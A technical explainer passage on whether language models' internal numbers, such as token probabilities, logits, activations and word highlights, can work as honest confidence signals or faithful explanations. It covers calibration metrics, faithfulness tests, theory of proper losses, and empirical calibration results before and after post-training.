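# Whether a neural network's internal numbers can serve as honest explanations or confidence signals

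## What the internal numbers are, and what an honest display requires

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. A training process, rather than a developer, sets the coefficients by adjusting them on examples. Every step of the calculation produces numbers. In a language model, which is a network that produces text, these include a score for each piece of text the model could write next. Developers can display some of these numbers on a screen, for example as "84% confident" beside an answer or as a colour over the words of a question that supposedly mattered most. A readout is any number, highlight or text that comes from a model's internals and is shown to a person.

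People want readouts of a model's internal numbers as confidence signals, which should help a user decide how far to rely on an answer, or as explanations, which should show why the model gave it. Either kind of readout can mislead a user even when the software displays the number accurately, because the number may not mean what the user thinks it means.

### From a question to a chosen word

Suppose a user types "Which river runs through Vienna?" The software cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process, the model keeps a running vector at each position in the text, and every layer adds to that vector twice. An attention block brings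 in information from earlier positions, with attention weights that set how much comes from where. A feed-forward block then transforms the result. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The vector $h_\ell$ is an activation: the numbers the network computes at one layer for one input position.

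An activation has no unit and no label. Ferrando and colleagues show why with a toy network of two matrices. If you rotate the vector that passes between them and undo the rotation in the second matrix, the intermediate numbers change but the output stays exactly the same. The argument is weaker for the values inside a feed-forward block, where a non-linear function acts on each value separately. A single value there is more likely to mean something by itself, but someone still has to find out what it means.

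After the last layer, the model rescales the final activation and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one set of coefficients for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token an unnormalised score, called a logit. Researchers can also apply the same matrix to the activation at a middle layer, a technique called the logit lens. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the resulting scores pseudo-logits. They are the scores the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. They tend to be spread over many tokens in early layers and concentrated on fewer in later ones, so a display of a middle layer's top word shows an intermediate result.

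A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. In the form that *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) gives, with $z_i$ for the logit of token $i$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A model with a vocabulary of only three tokens, "Danube", "Rhine" and "Inn", might give them logits of 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, which total 0.99 because of rounding.

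Adding 10 to logits of 4, 2 and 1 gives 14, 12 and 11, but the probabilities stay the same. Every exponential grows by the same factor, which cancels when softmax divides each one by their sum. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, and a single logit carries no information about confidence. A screen that showed "score: 14" would display a number whose size is arbitrary.

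Dividing the logits changes the probabilities. Developers often divide them by a number called the temperature before softmax, to make the output more or less varied. At a temperature of 2, the example's logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. "Danube" still leads, and nothing in the layers below has changed, but the number that a user might read as the model's confidence has dropped by 21 percentage points. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes temperature scaling, in which researchers use the same division to make the probabilities match outcomes better, fitting the temperature on held-out data.

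Finally, the software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, or simply takes the most probable one, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. Each token's probability therefore depends on all the text before it, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59. To compare answers of different lengths, researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.9 for the same answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that researchers have to make such choices even for a multiple-choice question, including which tokens count as the answer, and that these choices change the measured confidence.

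### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence number refers to some event, here called the target event. For most users, that event is "this answer is correct". Confidence numbers are calibrated if they match how often the target event occurs, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. Calibration describes a batch of answers, not a single one. A model that gives every answer 0.7 confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, though nobody could use its scores to pick out the errors.

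The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between the share of correct answers and the average confidence, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.84 and 60 of them are right, the gap in that bin is 24 points. If it gives another 100 answers with a confidence of 0.50 and only 5 are right, the gap in that bin is 45 points. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.345, which is very poor.

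As a ranking, though, the same scores are quite good, since nearly all the right answers sit in the higher group. This property is discrimination, and its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\bigr)$$

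Here $s$ is the score, $x^+$ a correctly answered question and $x^-$ a wrongly answered one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the score ranks questions no better than chance, and 1 means every correctly answered question scores higher than every wrongly answered one. With ties counted as half, the AUROC for the 200 answers is 0.81.

The table compares three ways of scoring these 200 answers. The last column gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better.

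| Confidence shown for the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 and 0.50 | 0.345 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 0.325 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.60 and 0.05 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.14 |

In the middle row, every answer gets the overall success rate, 65 out of 200, as its score. This makes the ECE zero but the score useless for telling answers apart, a loophole that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn about. The bottom row shows recalibration, a correction that researchers fit on labelled examples. It corrects the scores but keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. The ECE also depends on where researchers draw the bins. If they merge a bin whose scores are 20 points too high with an equally full one whose scores are 20 points too low, the errors cancel out.

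Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC the less useful measure for deployment, because it ignores whether the numbers match how often the answers are correct. That seems right for a user who reads "84%" on a screen. It is less clear for a hospital that wants to double-check the least certain tenth of its answers, because that only requires ranking them. Rescaling the numbers without changing their order can also fix poor calibration, but not a poor ranking.

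### Faithful and plausible explanations

Calibration doesn't test an explanation, which concerns why the model gave an answer, right or wrong. The basic distinction for explanations is between faithful and plausible. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) takes these terms from earlier work and argues that researchers should evaluate the two properties separately. An explanation can have one property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing account of how the model reached it. If the account is false, the judge may rely on reasons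 that played no part in the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude in the same paper that human judgement of explanations measures only plausibility, and that better user performance is no evidence of faithfulness. In their thought experiment, a system colours words in the input, supposedly to show what mattered. It colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking displays and distrust the odd ones, and their decisions improve. Yet every display is false as an account of the model's reasoning. The displays help users because they contain a hidden confidence signal, presented as an explanation.

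They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and anyone who looks will find inputs where it deviates from what the model did. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this into something researchers can measure. Their principle is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. If changing a patient's age flips a model's diagnosis, a faithful explanation of the first diagnosis should have mentioned age. In their test a second model sees a question and the first model's answer, then predicts how the first model will answer a similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible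 improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) measures how much an explanation improves predictions of a model's behavior, as a share of the possible improvement. If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the NSG is 30%. Across the 18 models in this study, NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor that read them made the wrong prediction. The explanations were text that models wrote about themselves, so these results are only a comparison for readouts of internal numbers.

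The coloured-words system would probably fail this test, because random words don't help anyone predict what the model will do when the input changes. That makes prediction a better test than user performance. Passing it still doesn't prove that an explanation is right, since the explanation could correctly describe a pattern in the model's behaviour but be wrong about the mechanism that produces it.

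### Four conditions for an honest readout

An honest readout has to meet four conditions. They organize the evidence in the following sections, but the field has no established standard of this kind.

1. The software reports the number correctly.
2. The number tracks the target event, or the cause, for which the display offers it.
3. The reader understands it as that.
4. All this still holds on new inputs and after further training.

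A display can mislabel log-probabilities because the reported values may differ from those used to draw tokens. According to its documentation, the current version of vLLM, a program for running language models, by default returns log-probabilities from the model's raw output, before temperature and other adjustments. In the Vienna example at a temperature of 2, vLLM would draw "Danube" with a probability of 0.63 but report the logarithm of its raw probability, 0.84. A developer can switch between four reporting modes. Both numbers are correct, but a display is accurate only if its label matches the mode.

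The condition about the target event is harder to meet. If the logits are still 4, 2 and 1 but the three tokens are "Danube", "The" and "It", the model may be about to write "Danube", "The Danube" or "It is the Danube", all of which are correct. The 0.84 is then only the probability that the answer starts with "Danube", which is too low as a measure of confidence in the answer itself. With other wordings, the probability can be too high. Researchers test this condition by comparing scores with outcomes and, for explanations, by changing something in the model or its input and observing the result.

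A model's written reports about itself can also fail to measure what they appear to measure. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models an impossible data-submission task and a tool that was described as providing relief but did not change the task. After using the tool, the models rated their own "aversiveness" an average of 1.17 points lower on a seven-point scale, though none of the study's 200 runs succeeded. Szeider leaves open the possibility that the ratings tracked some internal state that the wording altered, but they did not track the state of the task.

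Even a number that tracks what it is meant to measure can mislead a reader who thinks it measures something else. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, observe that a probability for a single event does not specify the class of events it refers to. They asked people in five cities what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. A majority gave the meteorologists' reading, that rain follows on three out of ten days like today, only in New York. People in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan preferred "30% of the time", followed by "in 30% of the area". A bare "84%" beside a model's answer is ambiguous in the same way, since it could refer to 84% of answers to questions like this one, of all answers, or of next tokens.

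Highlights leave even more for the reader to interpret. People mark text for many reasons, such as summarising it or flagging something surprising, and *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) argues that readers assume whichever purpose seems plausible. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) shows that even a highlight that counts as faithful by construction can mislead readers in this way. In the systems it examines, one component selects words and another makes the prediction from those words alone. A reader assumes that the meaning of the selected words drove the prediction. But the selecting component could choose the answer itself and encode it in the position of the highlight, for example by marking words at the start of the text for one answer and at the end for another.

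Researchers tested whether the positions of highlights carry information by training a classifier to guess the system's decision from those positions alone, without the words. For one system, the classifier reached 41% accuracy on a news task where chance is 25%, and 69% on film reviews where chance is 50%. They acknowledge that this does not prove the predicting component used the pattern, though nothing in the design rules it out. Inspecting the model would not show how readers interpret the highlights, so that question can only be settled by experiments with people.

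The last condition is that a score be checked again for each new version of a model and each new kind of question. A score that works on one set of questions can fail on another, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* cites earlier work in which both accuracy and calibration got worse as inputs moved away from the training data. Calibration can also deteriorate while classification error falls, as Guo and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). Developers of language models take a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and train it further into an assistant. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, this post-training tends to damage calibration that was reasonably good on multiple-choice questions. Outsiders rarely get to see calibration measurements for new models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports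 for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them, though they present the review as an illustration and not a complete survey.

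## What theory says a probability or an activation can mean

Theory can explain why token probabilities, such as the 0.84 for "Danube", should match frequencies in text, and what else must be true for them to measure the chance that an answer is right. It also shows how far the argument about rotated activations applies to real language models.

### Why training favours calibrated token probabilities

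Developers train a base model on a very large collection of text. At each position the training software looks up which token really follows and computes the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

$$\ell = -\ln p(\text{actual next token})$$

A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. Training changes the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

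Suppose a certain phrase continues with "Paris" 70% of the time. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of $q$, and we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, the expected loss is $-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q)$, which is 0.69 at $q = 0.5$, 0.61 at $q = 0.7$ and 0.76 at $q = 0.9$. The loss is lowest at exactly 0.7, the true frequency, and a loss with this property is called a proper loss.

No real model reaches the lowest loss that any predictor could have, but for yes-or-no predictions, a much weaker condition is enough for calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when its loss can't be lowered by any rule that changes only its outputs, such as "replace each 0.9 with 0.7".

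If the model is calibrated, the event happens in 90% of the cases that received 0.9, and because the loss is proper, no other single number would do better for those cases. If the model is not calibrated, replacing each output with the observed frequency among the cases that received it would lower the loss. This proof does not assume that the model is accurate.

Real networks can't represent every possible replacement rule, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for gentle adjustments, in which similar outputs get similar corrections. They define a gap between the model's loss and the lowest loss that such an adjustment $\kappa$ could reach:

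$$\text{gap}(f) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y, f(x))\bigr] - \min_{\kappa}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))\bigr]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for input $x$ and $y$ is the outcome. For the squared loss, the gap is small if and only if the calibration error is small, as measured by a smoothed variant of the ECE. A similar result holds for cross-entropy, with a slightly different measure.

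Błasiok and colleagues argue that a trained network should have a small gap because a few extra layers could carry out any simple correction to its outputs. If such a correction would lower the loss, training should already have made it. They offer this as a plausible explanation, not a theorem about training in practice. The argument also fails for some simpler models. In their counterexample, one class of data points is spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3, so the correct probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so its outputs are badly calibrated even at the lowest loss it can reach.

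The condition also concerns the loss on new data, while training lowers the loss on the training data. Błasiok and colleagues think this explains why an earlier generation of image classifiers was overconfident. Those networks fitted small datasets almost perfectly, and their loss on new images was much higher. Language models train on so much text that the two losses stay close.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies similar reasoning to whole responses. It considers all the responses to which a model gives more than a certain probability. If the model gives this group too much or too little probability overall, the loss can be lowered by multiplying the group's probabilities by some common factor other than 1, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1. Training should therefore remove the mismatch. This is a weaker property than a low ECE because it covers only one threshold.

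In all these arguments about language models, the probability is that a piece of text occurs, not that it is true. If 80% of the documents on a topic repeat the same mistake, a calibrated model will give the mistake a probability of about 0.8. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a model that predicts text well should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. For example, a model that has no information about a person's birthday predicts best by spreading its probability over many dates, so a date drawn from them will usually be wrong.

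### From the next token to the meaning of an answer

A multiple-choice question avoids part of this problem, since a single token such as "B" is the whole answer. In open-ended questions, a model can express one answer in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.50, "It's Paris" 0.25 and "The capital of France is Paris" 0.15. The most probable string has a probability of only 0.50, but the three strings together give the answer Paris a probability of 0.90.

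A developer also has to decide how to treat the remaining 0.10. If 0.06 goes to other cities and 0.04 to replies that name no city, the developer could report 0.90, or could drop the 0.04 and rescale, which raises the 0.90 to about 0.94. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls the probability that falls outside the listed meanings "unexpressed mass".

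Nakkiran and colleagues formalise the grouping with a function $B$ that assigns each possible output $z$ to a class. For a question $x$, the probability of class $k$ is the sum over all the strings in it:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

Suppose we group a model's possible answers into classes by meaning. The model's semantic confidence is the total probability of the most likely class. The model is semantically calibrated if, for example, that class is correct for 70% of the questions where semantic confidence is 70%. Calibrated token probabilities don't guarantee this, because token calibration averages over all contexts, and errors that cancel in that average may not cancel when we add the probabilities of strings with the same meaning. Base models also aren't trained directly for semantic calibration.

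The proposed explanation extends the argument about adjustments that lower the loss. Suppose the model is right only 80% of the time across all questions with a semantic confidence of 0.90. Multiplying the probability of every string in the largest class by 4/9 and then rescaling the total to 1 would lower the confidence to 0.80. In the Paris example, the three strings would drop to 0.44, 0.22 and 0.13, which add up to 0.80 before rounding. Their proportions stay the same, so the loss changes only through the split between the largest class and everything else. Leaving out the part that does not change, the average loss over these questions falls from 0.545 to 0.500. A simple adjustment would therefore lower the loss of a model with this flaw.

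Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any way of grouping the outputs, a model has perfectly calibrated confidence in its top class if and only if no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. They also prove a version for approximately calibrated models.

They have not proved that real models satisfy the condition. Instead, they assume that pretraining leaves a base model with no easily learned adjustment that would lower its loss. Earlier work supports this assumption with a theorem about what slightly larger networks can represent, which is weaker than a result about actual training.

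Another open question is when these adjustments are easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris-type answers less likely, it would have to shift the probabilities of its first token in the right direction. This requires some internal estimate of what answer it is likely to give. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if such estimates are available at each step, a small additional circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities, but they don't prove that training would find this circuit.

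This leads to the conjecture that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. It does not have to be able to identify the correct answer. The conjecture covers only the confidence in the top answer, so if a model gave "Paris 90%, Lyon 6%", the theory would provide no reason to trust the 6%.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the conjecture on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). The prompts asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or, for the mathematics problems, a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. They drew 50 responses to each question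 at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning, using text-matching rules or a second language model. The semantic confidence was the fraction of responses in the largest group.

Across more than 650 such evaluations, only base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Nearly all of these models were, including those with under a billion parameters. Larger or more accurate base models were no better calibrated than the others.

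Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. The most informative comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one trained further on example answers with the same cross-entropy loss, and one that then also went through direct preference optimization. This last method trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses and does not use a proper loss. The third model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory well, though it is a single family of models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also reports higher accuracy but worse calibration after instruction tuning.

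Chain-of-thought answers to mathematics problems were poorly calibrated too, even from base models, which were unexpectedly underconfident. If 30 of 50 responses agree on one number, the semantic confidence is 0.60, but on GSM8K the most common answer was almost always right. The same base models were calibrated on the same kind of problem when they had to answer immediately. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the difference by the purpose of written reasoning, which is to let a model reach an answer it could not have predicted from the question.

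They also tested this explanation more directly by training a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 models to predict, from the question, the distribution of the model's own final answers in each of the three response styles. Where the add-on predicted this distribution well, the original model tended to be well calibrated. The worst cases were the chain-of-thought settings and the smallest model answering in sentences. The test covered only 15 combinations of model and response style, all on GSM8K, so it supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The method has the practical advantage of not needing correct answers.

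The positive result has a fairly narrow scope for displaying confidence to users. It concerns base models, while the public mostly uses post-trained assistants. It requires sampling many responses to each question, and even with 50, the estimate of a true confidence of 0.70 has a sampling error of about 6 percentage points. The questions must also resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect that models could be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) adds that the result did not settle what happens in long answers that require several steps of reasoning.

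### Chance, ignorance and wording

Even a calibrated softmax probability does not identify the source of the uncertainty. A model could give "heads" a probability of 0.5 because the text describes a fair coin, or give a person's name 0.5 because its training left it unable to choose between two candidates. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it lies in the events themselves, and the second epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge. The 0.50 for the string "Paris" has a third source, the choice of wording.

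Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, separated chance from ignorance by using prompts with known odds. They gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten tasks, such as flipping a coin or picking a playing card, and told them to reply only with the result. They ran each prompt five times unchanged and five times with an added phrase such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". They then compared the probability of the token the model produced with the true odds.

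Both models answered "heads" in all ten coin flips. The table shows the average probabilities for four of the tasks when the prompt specified a fair or random choice.

| Task | True probability of one outcome | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Roll a die | 0.167 | 0.924 | 0.593 |
| Pick a playing card | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.994 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

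Toney-Wails and Wails counted every answer as valid. A probability of 0.999 for "heads" is appropriate if it means the chance that the reply is acceptable, but it is off by about 50 percentage points if a user takes it as the chance that a fair coin lands heads. A model that imitated a coin perfectly would instead give "heads" 0.5, and a confidence display would show 50% beside an answer that cannot be wrong.

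In follow-up conversations, both models described the correct odds in words, so their token probabilities measured what they were about to write rather than a lack of knowledge about coins or dice.

The experiment is small, and some of its numbers should be read with caution. The services revealed only the 20 most probable tokens, and some answers consisted of several tokens. The DeepSeek model also answered "4" in all ten die rolls, although the recorded probabilities of "4" averaged only 0.3 for the plain prompt and 0.593 for the fair die. If the software had drawn the answers independently from those probabilities, the chance of ten fours would have been less than one in a thousand. The reported probabilities may therefore not be the ones that determined the answers. The coin flips with GPT-4.1 don't have this problem.

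These results don't contradict the theory about base models, because both systems had gone through post-training. But even a perfectly calibrated base model would not have to give "heads" a probability of 0.5, because it would match how often people write "heads" in such a context, which may differ from how often coins land heads.

Further training can bring a language model's probabilities closer to known odds. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 models on requests for random numbers from 24 families of probability distributions. One method lists the valid outputs, calculates how much probability each next token should get, and trains the model to match. The other trains the model on numbers drawn from the distribution. On 12 families not used in training, the typical error fell by a factor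 of two to four. Some models became worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic.

Baldelli and colleagues distinguish this kind of calibration from calibration about what a model knows. After the fine-tuning, the models also spread their first-token probability over 10 to 100 times as many tokens when answering open requests such as "name a city". A confidence display based on token probability would then show lower confidence, even though the models had not lost any knowledge of cities.

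### High confidence far from the training data

Calibration is an average over inputs of a certain kind, so it doesn't limit a model's confidence on completely different inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this confidence can become arbitrarily high for one class of networks.

Their theorem covers classifiers built with the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Starting from an input $x$, multiply all its values by a growing factor $\alpha$. Because there are only finitely many regions and each is convex, the scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there.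 From then on, the logit of class $k$ has the form

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed in that region. The class with the largest $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ pulls further and further ahead of the others. With two classes whose products are 2 and 1, and constants of zero, the difference between the logits is simply $\alpha$. Softmax then gives the leading class 0.73 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.993 at $\alpha = 5$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 10$. The network has no evidence for any class out there, but its confidence approaches 1.

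The theorem assumes that no two classes have exactly the same coefficients in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. It holds for almost every direction. Dividing the logits by a temperature doesn't help, because a large enough $\alpha$ offsets the division.

The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, but image pixels have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues therefore tested each of four trained classifiers on 10,000 images of random noise. For each image, they looked for the smallest scaling factor that raised the classifier's confidence to 99.9%. They then forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range and counted how many still had confidence above 95%.

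| Training data | Mean confidence on real test images | Median factor for 99.9% confidence on noise | Share above 95% after return to valid range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.991 | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.980 | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects, 10 classes) | 0.949 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (objects, 100 classes) | 0.751 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The failure therefore also occurs with valid images, though the theorem does not cover them. Hein and colleagues reduced it by training networks to give every class equal probability on noise and on the most misleading images close to noise. The share above 95% then fell to 3.4% or less on three datasets but was still 50.2% on SVHN. High confidence also remained possible if an input was scaled without limit.

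Other classifier designs can limit confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove that classifiers based on the distance to stored training examples give nearly equal probabilities to all classes when an input is far from all of those examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding a specially constructed class and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes.

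The ReLU theorem does not apply directly to the language models described earlier. Their attention blocks use softmax and their layers rescale activations, so the logits are not linear within regions. Users also can't scale up a sentence the way the theorem scales up an input. But the theorem does disprove the general idea that a softmax output must drop when a network has no relevant data.

### Why the coordinates of an activation need not mean anything

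A token probability at least refers to a named token, but a single number in an activation may not refer to anything, judging by the earlier argument about rotating a vector between two matrices.

Take an activation with only two values, (3, 1), and suppose the next step reads it with the weights (2, 1). The result is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. Now rotate the activation by 45 degrees, which gives about (1.41, 2.83). Rotate the weights by the same angle, to about (0.71, 2.12). The result is 1.41 × 0.71 + 2.83 × 2.12, which is again 7. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) writes the general case as

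$$(hQ)(Q^{\top}W) = hW$$

where $h$ is the activation, $W$ the matrix that reads it and $Q$ a rotation. The second rotation cancels the first because $QQ^{\top}$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is.

Both versions of this network would give the same output for every input, but the first coordinate would be 3 in one version and 1.41 in the other. An interpretation of that coordinate could be right for both only if it also took into account how the rest of the network uses the vector. The length of the activation and its product with the reading weights are the same in both versions. A readout based on a direction in the space can therefore keep a stable meaning, as long as the direction rotates with the activations.

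The argument extends to the running vector in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, as long as a developer uses the same rotation in every part that writes to this vector or reads from it. *ARO* (2026) says these parts include the first step that turns tokens into vectors, all the layers and the final output matrix. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates language models without changing what they compute, so that they can run with 4-bit numbers.

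Normalization, which rescales the running vector before each block, complicates the argument. One common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the square root of the average of its squared coordinates. This is √5 for both (3, 1) and its rotated version, (1.41, 2.83), so the rotation causes no problem here. But many models then multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor, and a developer must move these factors into the neighbouring weights before applying the rotation.

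An older version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This turns (3, 1) into (1, −1) and (1.41, 2.83) into (−0.71, 0.71). The second result is shorter, so no rotation can turn one into the other. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes how to rewrite LayerNorm as RMSNorm by moving the subtraction into neighbouring linear steps, after which rotations work again.

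The argument fails for the neurons, the individual values inside a feed-forward block, because the block applies a non-linear function to them. ReLU, for example, turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). If you first rotate (3, −1) by 45 degrees, you get (2.83, 1.41), which ReLU leaves unchanged because both values are positive. Rotating back then gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the running vector outside the block can still be rotated, because the block's input weights cancel the rotation before the non-linear function and its output weights restore it afterwards, so the neurons' values stay the same.

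Neurons therefore have fixed axes, unlike the running vector, but the size of a neuron's value can still be arbitrary. With ReLU, a developer could double the weights and offset that feed into a neuron and halve the weights that lead out of it. This would double the neuron's value without changing the network's output.

The rotation argument also leaves open whether a coordinate of the running vector has a meaning in one particular trained model. Training could happen to align a coordinate with some property of the text, and only experiments on that model can show whether it did.

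## How well output probabilities match correctness

The theory about base models is about predicting which text comes next, but most people use post-trained assistants and want to know whether an answer is correct. Researchers can directly measure how well a model's scores match correctness by asking it questions with known answers.

### Early results, 2017 to 2023

Today's methods come largely from a few older studies, whose models are now out of date. One is the 2017 study of image classifiers by Guo and colleagues. On the small photographs of CIFAR-100, a 110-layer network misclassified 31% of the images, while an older five-layer design misclassified 45%. The older network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy, but the newer one was badly overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 1.3% without changing any predicted class.

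In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested whether temperature scaling still works when the data changes. They distorted test images with noise, blur and similar effects at five levels of severity. A temperature fitted on clean images worked well on other clean images, but the calibration error grew as the distortion increased. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks worked better on the distorted images.

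*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022), the first large study of language models, was more encouraging. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the larger base models' probabilities were close to the share of answers that were correct. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse. A model further trained with human feedback looked miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5, which turns a 99% to 1% split between two options into 86% to 14%, fixed most of the problem.

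The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, the base model had an ECE of 0.007, and the post-trained model had an ECE of 0.074.

### Calibration after post-training

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (June 2026) repeats the comparison with six open models. It treats the probability of each letter from A to D as the model's confidence in that option and calculates the ECE over all four options.

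| Model | ECE of the base model | ECE after post-training, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.242 |
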